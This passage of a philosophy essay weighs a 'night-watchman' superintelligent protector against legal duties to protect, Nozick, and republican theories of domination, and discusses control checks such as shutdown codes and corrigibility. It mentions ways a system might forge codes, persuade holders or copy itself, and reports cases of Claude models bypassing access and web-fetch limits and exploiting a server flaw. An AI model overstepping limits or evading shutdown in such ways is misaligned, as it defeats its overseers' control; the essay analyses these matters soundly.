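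The law also recognises cases in which officials create the danger themselves. LSU Law's *DeShaney v. Winnebago County Dept. of Soc. Serv* gives the example of a policeman who arrests a drunk man at night, drives him to the edge of town against his will and leaves him there. As the man walks home along an unlit highway, a car driven by someone else hits him. He would not have been on that road if the policeman had not left him there.

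The U.S. Supreme Court said that the county had done nothing to make Joshua more vulnerable. That is true of his ability to defend himself, since a four-year-old could not have fought off his father anyway, but the law also restrained the people who might have rescued him. A court had given the father custody, so a neighbour who took Joshua to safety would have risked prosecution. The hospital staff reported his injuries to the county and could lawfully do little else. In Nozick's state of nature, anyone may defend a child against an attacker. A state that forbids this takes away some of the child's protection without restraining him, and it is hard to see why it should owe him less than it owes a prisoner.

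Under the judgment, a state also may not selectively withhold protection from minorities it dislikes, even where it has no general duty to protect people. A steward's makers would find it hard to satisfy such a rule if they agreed to protect every country except Taiwan from invasion.

### How much should a protector know?

European human rights law gives states a broader duty. In 1988 a London teacher named Paget-Lewis shot and wounded Ahmet Osman, a pupil he had become obsessed with, and killed Ahmet's father. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the European Court of Human Rights held that if the authorities know, or should know, that someone's life is in real and immediate danger, they must do everything that can reasonably be expected of them to prevent a death. The duty applies even if the state neither restrained the victim nor created the danger. Under this rule Joshua would have had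 a much better case, since his caseworker had recorded his injuries month after month.

The European Court of Human Rights said that the police's duty to protect people must not impose an "impossible or disproportionate burden", because human behaviour is unpredictable and the police have to set priorities. It also wanted the police to respect people's rights when preventing crime. Global Health Rights' *Osman v. United Kingdom* reports that the Osmans lost on this point by seventeen votes to three. They had described a series of missed opportunities, but could not identify a stage at which the police knew or ought to have known that their lives were at real and immediate risk.

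Most of these limits reflect what human police can do. A steward would predict people more easily than police can and would rarely have to choose between two emergencies. If its duty covered every risk it could discover, it would have to watch everyone all the time.

*Fault, knowledge and risk within the framework of positive obligations* suggests a way to avoid this conclusion. It argues that when judges ask what a state "ought to have known", they are deciding how much it is reasonable to demand of the state and whether its failure caused the harm, as well as establishing facts. The makers of a steward would have to make the same kind of decision about how hard it should look for threats. They could say, for example, that it should act on a threat someone reports but should not search private messages for threats. Some people would then die whom a more intrusive steward would have saved.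 The makers would be responsible for that choice, but they could defend it on the grounds that saving those people would have meant searching everyone else's messages.

### Single murders and closed societies

Neyman's proposal, *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, leaves one-off murders to national governments, which can deal with them in the usual ways. Sunstein and Vermeule's argument would imply that this is a policy choice that needs justification. The major powers could instruct the ASI to prevent murders, and if they don't, people will die whom it could have saved.

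Neyman has a good reply if the duty to protect comes from disarming people. His steward would not stop anybody from locking their doors, fighting off an attacker or calling the police. People would be as well protected against ordinary murderers as they are now, so the steward would not owe them protection for this reason.

The reply fails when a government is committing the murders and the steward keeps out anyone who might help. Suppose a government kills fifty dissidents a year, and a neighbouring country sends troops to stop the killings. The steward prevents invasions, so it turns the troops back. The killings may be too few to count as genocide, but the steward has protected the killers from the only people who were going to stop them. It should therefore protect the dissidents itself or let the troops through.

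If no other country would have sent troops, the ban on invasion has not made the dissidents worse off. The steward then owes them no more than the guard owed the beekeeper. This result is disturbing because it gives the least protection to victims whom nobody else would have helped. The argument from disarmament can explain why a protector owes something to those it has made more vulnerable, but it cannot be a steward's only reason to care about anyone. The people who write the steward's instructions could avoid the problem by promising protection to everybody, which would make protecting them a duty the steward had taken on.

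Yudkowsky held that a closed society should not be left alone if its rulers tortured its members. Since every community would run on top of his Sysop, the prisoners of a "hell polis" could not escape unless the Sysop let them, and nobody outside could break in to free them. If the prisoners were software, the Sysop would also be running the computers on which they suffered. A Sysop that left them there would be helping to imprison them, so it would owe them rescue even on a very strict reading of Nozick.

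If a polis had sealed itself off before the Sysop existed, the Sysop would have done nothing to trap the prisoners, so Nozick's theory would permit it to rescue them but not require it to. Yudkowsky would probably not have cared whether the Sysop had helped to trap them, because he wanted it to be altruistic and did not think its concern for people should depend on what it owed them.

### Is it always safe to refuse?

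An agent can always obey every constraint on its own conduct, however many there are, as long as each only forbids certain acts and doing nothing is never one of them. But it may be unable to fulfill a duty to bring something about. For example, if two people are drowning in different parts of a lake and you have one boat, you may be unable to save both.

Anthropic relies on this property in the constitution it published in 2026 for its Claude AI models. The constitution includes a few hard constraints, such as never helping anyone make weapons that could kill large numbers of people. These constraints limit what Claude itself may do but do not require it to prevent other people from making such weapons. Claude can therefore always satisfy all of them by refusing. According to the constitution, refusing may still conflict with Claude's other values. But if Claude refuses to give someone instructions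 for making nerve gas, nobody loses anything they had a right to.

People who depend on a protector may have a right to more than its restraint. Let *p* again be the number of rights violations the protector itself commits. The guard who ignored the theft of the hives kept *p* at 0 because he owed the beekeeper nothing. If she had bought a policy and he had been on duty that night, she would have had a right to his help. Going home would then have broken the agency's contract with her and raised *p* to 1.

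A client of a protective agency buys protection only by permissible means, because she cannot buy a right to have the agency wrong somebody else. Suppose the agency can save her only by seizing the Marlows' rifles, which would violate the Marlows' rights. It breaks no promise to her by leaving the rifles alone, so its duties do not conflict.

| | Seize the rifles | Protect her by permissible means | Do nothing |
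|---|---|---|---|
| **The agency owes her no protection** | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **It owes her protection, and permissible means exist** | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **It owes her protection, but no permissible means exist** | 1 | Not available | 0 |

In each row, the agency has at least one option that violates nobody's rights, but in the middle row that option requires it to act. A protector on whom people already depend can therefore satisfy all its constraints together, though not always by refusing to act. Builders who want refusal to remain a safe choice would have to word the constraints to forbid only active harm. The protector could then abandon everyone it had promised to protect without violating any constraint.

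The bottom row is too lenient when the protector is the reason its clients have no other defence. Suppose a steward persuades a country to dismantle its missile defences and promises to stop any attack. An enemy then fires a missile from a ship full of kidnapped civilians and prepares to launch more, which the steward can stop only by sinking the ship. If it refuses, it avoids killing the civilians, but the people it disarmed will die. Saying that it promised to protect them only by permissible means does not excuse it, just as the policeman who left a drunk man at the edge of town is not excused by having done nothing to him after driving away.

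The steward may still be right to refuse to sink the ship. But that would not excuse it for having disarmed the country if it could have foreseen that an enemy might use innocent people as a shield. The steward should have considered this before asking the country to give up its defences, and should have let the country keep them unless it could promise to replace them without killing innocent people.

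## What keeps a protector without rivals within its limits?

A client of the valley agency who thinks it charges too much or judges badly can threaten to leave only while there is another agency to join. Nozick's minimal state is organised like a firm. As Mack describes it in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it has executives, a board, shareholders and clients, but no legislature, elections or citizens. Ordinary firms behave well partly because their rivals would otherwise take their customers. Mack points out that Nozick's firm can't have serious rivals, because enough competition to keep its prices down and its service good would be too much for it to count as a state.

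The only other restraint Mack can see is some kind of constitution, and Nozick doesn't mention one. An agency might bind itself to constitutional rules to reassure people thinking of joining. Suppose the valley agency promises its first hundred families that it will never search a house without a warrant from an outside judge. Ten years later, the agency protects everyone in the valley, and the judge has no guards. Breaking the promise would violate the families' rights, but nobody could stop the agency from doing it.

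### Leaving a community and leaving its protector

In the last part of *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*, Nozick relied on people's freedom to leave. He did not believe that one kind of society could be best for everyone, and asked readers to imagine cavemen trying to design the best society for all time. He proposed a "framework for utopia", in which people form whatever communities they like and anyone may leave one to try another, so a badly run community has to improve or lose its members. A commune can abolish private property, and a monastery can tell its members when to get up, because people who dislike the rules can go elsewhere.

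Nozick called this framework equivalent to the minimal state. It protects communities from one another and protects people who want to leave them. But someone who moves from one community to another still has the same protector. In Nozick's time, a person who objected to the protector could try to emigrate. A steward responsible for the whole Solar System would leave nowhere to go, and Neyman's steward would also stop people from claiming large parts of space. The freedom to leave would therefore restrain every institution except the steward.

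According to Mack, Nozick also wrote that the framework might have no "central authority". That would remove the single protector nobody can leave. However, someone would still have to stop those Nozick called imperialistic utopians, who want to force everyone into one kind of community.

### The kind master

A protector might always stay within its limits and still be objectionable. The philosopher Philip Pettit is the best-known modern defender of republicanism, a political tradition that defines freedom as the absence of domination. People are dominated when they are subject to another's unchecked power to interfere, whether or not that power is used. *Digital Domination* (2025) gives the usual example of a slave whose kindly master never interferes but could at any moment. The slave is unfree on the republican definition, but would be free if freedom were only the absence of interference.

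People can also interfere without dominating. On Pettit's definition, one person dominates another to the extent that they can interfere in the other's choices "on an arbitrary basis". Power is arbitrary if nothing forces its holder to take account of what the people affected think their interests are. A government interferes with people when it taxes them, but it need not dominate them if they can challenge the tax in court and vote the government out.

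Nozick's theory provides no basis for this republican complaint. A steward that never broke a side-constraint would have violated nobody's rights, and Nozick did not think that having great power was wrong in itself. A republican would still object to the steward, as to a kind master, because it could interfere with people if it chose to.

*Friendly AI will still be our master* (Sparrow, 2023) applies Pettit's theory to superintelligence. In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky said that if we are lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Many researchers have since tried to work out how to make a superintelligence friendly. Sparrow argues that even if they succeed, we would not be free, because a pet with a kind owner is still a pet. We would have good reason to flatter the machine, as dogs try to please the people who feed them. We would also fail Pettit's "eyeball test", which asks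 whether people can look one another in the eye as equals.

Sparrow argues that a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them. Their last resort is to overthrow it, and nobody could overthrow a superintelligence. On this view, we would not be free even under a friendly AI that asked what we wanted and then did it. Even if it would never want to harm us, it still could if it wanted to. We would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to act against our interests. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit, and adds that a machine with a fixed idea of our interests might be wrong about them.

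Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects that the same reasoning would show that we should not want God to exist. A perfectly good God could also interfere with us whenever he liked, and we couldn't overthrow him. To avoid this conclusion, Luck suggests that we should not want to be so free that nobody could ever dominate us for the right reasons. For example, humanity might become rich and decadent with the help of a superintelligence, then decide to wipe out every alien civilisation that might one day threaten its comforts. If the AI cannot act against human interests, the aliens die. A future in which it steps in and saves them is better, although the AI in that future dominates us.

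This example suits a night watchman particularly well, because the AI interferes only to stop an attack. It persuades us partly because we are told that the AI interferes for the right reasons. People living under a steward would have to find out whether its reasons were right, and might have no way to. Luck is not confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us.

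### Does power corrupt machines?

In 2001 Yudkowsky argued that people fear power because they live among other people, who have an innate tendency to abuse it. He thought evolution had produced this tendency and saw no reason to expect it in other kinds of minds. He concluded that a friendly AI should gain as much power as it can, as fast as it can. He also wrote of his Sysop that "omnipotence does not imply meddlesomeness".

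He was right that a very powerful system need not interfere. A republican can agree, because a kind slave master doesn't interfere either. Pettit objects to the slave being in the master's power, and a prediction about how the master will behave doesn't change that.

Yudkowsky's claim is also doubtful as a prediction. He said his conclusion depended strictly on the premise that only humans can be corrupted by power. But an AI might seek power without enjoying it, because power is useful for most purposes. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (Rost, 2026) cites a proof by Turner and colleagues that, in environments with certain symmetries, the best strategies tend to gain power and keep it. A steward could also do great harm without being corrupt, if its makers had given it a bad definition of an attack.

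Republican theorists have a better way to defend a powerful protector. Pettit thought that a decision is not arbitrary if the people it affects can "more or less effectively contest" it. So a protector need not dominate anyone, provided that the people it protects share control over it. Pettit even wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the kind of government he recommended.

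Rost doubts that they could. Theories of government assume that rulers and ruled have roughly comparable minds. Legislators who don't understand the central bank's models can hire other economists to explain them, but nobody could explain a superintelligence to them. Transparency, accountability and the power to remove a ruler normally work as separate safeguards. Rost argues that under a superintelligence they would weaken together, because all three depend on people being able to tell what it is doing.

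This is less serious for a night watchman than for a general ruler, because some of its results are easy to see. People can tell whether there is a Russian army in Poland without following the steward's reasoning. But most people couldn't check its reports of attacks it had prevented. If it announced that it had stopped forty engineered viruses last year and needed to search more homes, they would have to take its word for both claims.

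### Four proposed checks

In *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, Neyman suggests several ways to control a steward. One is to let the world's major powers amend its duties or retire it by consensus. The rules would not name the United States or China, since either might be unimportant in a hundred years.

Requiring consensus makes it hard for one country to capture the steward, but it also makes mistakes hard to correct. If five powers each had an independent 80 per cent chance of supporting a needed change, all five would support it only about 33 per cent of the time. With ten powers, this falls to about 11 per cent. The real chance could be lower, because a power that benefits from a mistake has a reason to veto the correction. The rule also gives control to governments, so most of the people subject to the steward would have no direct share in that control.

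If the rules don't name the major powers, somebody has to decide which countries count. Neyman suggests that the steward could settle unclear points by simulating what a panel of people would agree on. The steward might then have to decide whether the countries trying to retire it were entitled to. Kolt (2026) warns in *Superintelligence and Law* that AI systems that influence the rules governing them could have an incentive to make those rules more lenient.

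Another proposal is to divide the steward's work among several systems. One might guard against biological attacks while another prevents the use of unsafe AI. Or one system could decide what to do, a second check that the action is within the steward's powers, and a third carry it out, rather like the branches of the American government.

Suppose each of the three systems has a 1 per cent chance of failing to reject a forbidden action. If the failures are independent, all three will fail in one case in a million. But systems trained from the same base model might share a flaw. If that flaw made all three fail in one case in 200, a joint failure would be at least 5,000 times as likely. Kolt expects AI agents that make and enforce law to rely on a handful of base models, so their mistakes could be highly correlated.

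Dividing the steward into three parts is still one of the better proposals, because one part can block an action by withholding an approval the others need, without having to overpower them. But it protects people more against errors than against domination. American voters can replace the people who run two of the three branches of their government, whereas nobody outside the steward could stop its three parts if they agreed.

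The separate American and Chinese night watchmen that Neyman imagines could oversee each other. Each would be strong enough to resist the other and have a reason to expose the other's abuses. But this would bring back the rivalry between superintelligences that a single steward was supposed to end. If the two systems avoided conflict by always agreeing, they would be more like Nozick's federation of agencies, and their clients would again face one dominant protector.

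The two systems might also have separate jurisdictions. In Neyman's example, the Chinese system oversees the United States and its allies, while the American one oversees the rest of the world. This would make each government less able to use its own system against the other, but it would give people little control over their protector. Americans would live under a system built in China, and people in countries that built neither system, such as Brazil, would have no say over either.

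Separate jurisdictions would help more if people could move between them. A family that disliked one protector could move to the other's jurisdiction, which would restore some of the competition that Mack finds missing from Nozick's state. The protectors would have to let people leave and differ enough to make moving worthwhile. If they jointly banned building other superintelligences, the family would be subject to the ban under either one.

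### Who holds the switch?

Neyman's steward has to prevent anyone from building a comparably powerful system that isn't aligned to it. A system strong enough to stop the steward by force would be comparably powerful, so the steward could allow it only if it were aligned to the steward, and then it would not be an independent check.

Neyman suggests avoiding this by giving the steward no weapons and having it keep the peace through diplomacy. Countries could then defy the steward if it went too far, but an invader could defy it too.

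It might be better to separate the power to stop the steward from the power to replace it. Suppose seven countries must keep sending the steward codes, and it shuts down if enough of them stop. Those countries could shut it down without having a superintelligence of their own to replace it. This leaves open how many of them it should take.

| Countries needed for a shutdown | Countries an aggressor needs, including itself | Countries needed to block a justified shutdown |
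|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 7 | 7 | 1 |

If one country can switch the steward off alone, any country planning an invasion can do that first. If all seven must agree to a shutdown, as under Neyman's rule, a single country that benefits from the steward's abuses can keep it running. The middle row looks like the best compromise, though four countries could still shut the steward down to attack the other three.

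Any switch also depends on the steward leaving it alone. A system much cleverer than the people holding the codes might forge the codes, talk the holders into cooperating, or copy itself to other computers. Yudkowsky discussed a similar problem in 2001 with a counter he proposed to track an AI's improvements to itself. After 50,000 improvements that no programmer had reviewed, the AI would stop improving itself and call for its programmers. If it reached 51,000, it would save its state and shut down. He thought this might work on a simple system, but an advanced one could notice the counter and remove it. "Beyond a certain point, safeguards must be cooperative", he wrote, meaning that the AI must see a reason to keep them.

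AI researchers call a system corrigible if it cooperates with people who want to correct it or shut it down. Rost describes it as an open question whether anyone can make a system corrigible if it is capable enough to resist. A corrigible steward would differ from the kind master because its human controllers could direct it, rather than merely hope it treated them well. But they would have this control only while the steward remained willing to obey, because they could not force it. Everyone else would also have to worry about what the controllers might do with an obedient superintelligence.

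### Many watchers instead of one

In *Cyber, Nano, and AGI Risks*, Peterson, Miller and Duettmann argue against having a single protector. They think a takeover by one AI would be, at best, a "Benevolent Dictator" scenario. Following Karl Popper, they think political philosophy advanced when people stopped asking who should rule and began to ask whether there had to be a single ruler. They argue that if we know how to make one superintelligence serve human interests, we should also know how to stop it from taking over. They would use that knowledge to create many AI systems that serve different people and keep one another in check. Civilisation, they argue, already contains states and large companies far more capable than any individual, and it has mostly survived them because they have different aims and usually gain by cooperating.

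They would still need some way to stop attacks with advanced weapons. They propose a "mutually-watching system of watchers", spread among many parties, that would act at once against any watcher that malfunctioned. The system would keep its findings hidden from human beings unless something it found met criteria agreed in advance. They cite ThinThread, a surveillance system that William Binney began at the US National Security Agency, which kept people's data encrypted unless a judge found probable cause to connect them with a serious crime. The agency cancelled ThinThread shortly before the attacks of 11 September 2001 and eventually replaced it with a similar system that lacked these protections. To prevent this kind of change, the watchers' design would be public, and everyone would switch the system on at the same time.

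Peterson and colleagues say their watchers would together maintain "an effective monopoly of force", so their proposal is closer to Nozick's federation of agencies than to a world without a protector. Someone who disliked the watchers' rules would still have nowhere to go. But no single watcher could change those rules, and people could correct a faulty watcher without having to defeat a sole protector.

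The main objection to having several superintelligences check one another is Yudkowsky's deck of cards, in which one of them sooner or later turns out to be an aggressor. The others might be able to stop it. If one of a hundred equally powerful systems attacks, and winning a battle takes roughly equal strength, the other ninety-nine should win easily. But their numbers won't save them if a surprise attack can destroy any number of opponents before they respond. Yudkowsky also accepted that if no single entity could be trusted with power, a friendly AI would have to support several independent civilisations.

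Peterson and colleagues recognise that one side might be ready to deploy its defences before the others and launch a surprise attack. Even if nobody wanted a war, fear of such an attack would give each side a reason to strike first, much as fear drives the feud in the valley. "We see no simple answer to this challenge", they write. Their proposal would be far safer if defenders could survive a first strike, but people would have to choose between one protector and many before they knew whether defenders could.

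### When the law never misses

Laws also change because people break them. Human police and courts detect only some offences. Kolt warns that AI agents could make enforcement "perfect", finding and punishing even the smallest breach. People could then no longer resist an unjust law through civil disobedience. Those who tried to challenge a law legally might be punished before a court heard them.

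In 1960 four Black students sat down at the whites-only lunch counter of a store in Greensboro, North Carolina, and refused to leave. The protest spread to other cities, and within six months the store was serving Black customers at the counter. A protector that perfectly enforced the owner's property rights, as they were accepted in 1960, would have removed the students within seconds or locked the door before they arrived. Many people now think the owner had no right to exclude the students, and the protector would have prevented a protest that helped to change the accepted view.

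Neyman's steward would leave laws such as those on lunch counters to national governments, but it would perfectly enforce a few rules of its own. Suppose most people came to believe that the ban on rival superintelligences no longer served its purpose. If humans enforced the ban, a laboratory could break it openly and argue its case in court. The steward would stop the laboratory before its system was running. Because only a consensus of the major powers could change the rule, the ban could last for decades after most people had turned against it.

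### Do today's systems keep to their limits?

A corrigible steward would have to accept a limit even when getting around it would help with its task. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which versions of Claude did not accept such limits. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required an access token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits on its web-fetching tool. It also exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, and submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have.

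Anthropic reported that these cases had minimal real-world effects and were much less severe than the cybersecurity incidents it had disclosed in July and September. We also can't infer from them how often Claude respects such limits. Still, a system can ignore a limit without wanting power or wishing anyone harm, because the limit gets in the way of an ordinary task. A steward might do the same if a rule against searching homes kept it from finding a weapon.

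*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic could do this because it controls the computers on which it tests Claude. The makers of a steward would be much less able to experiment, because the steward would be designed to resist any change they had not agreed on in advance.
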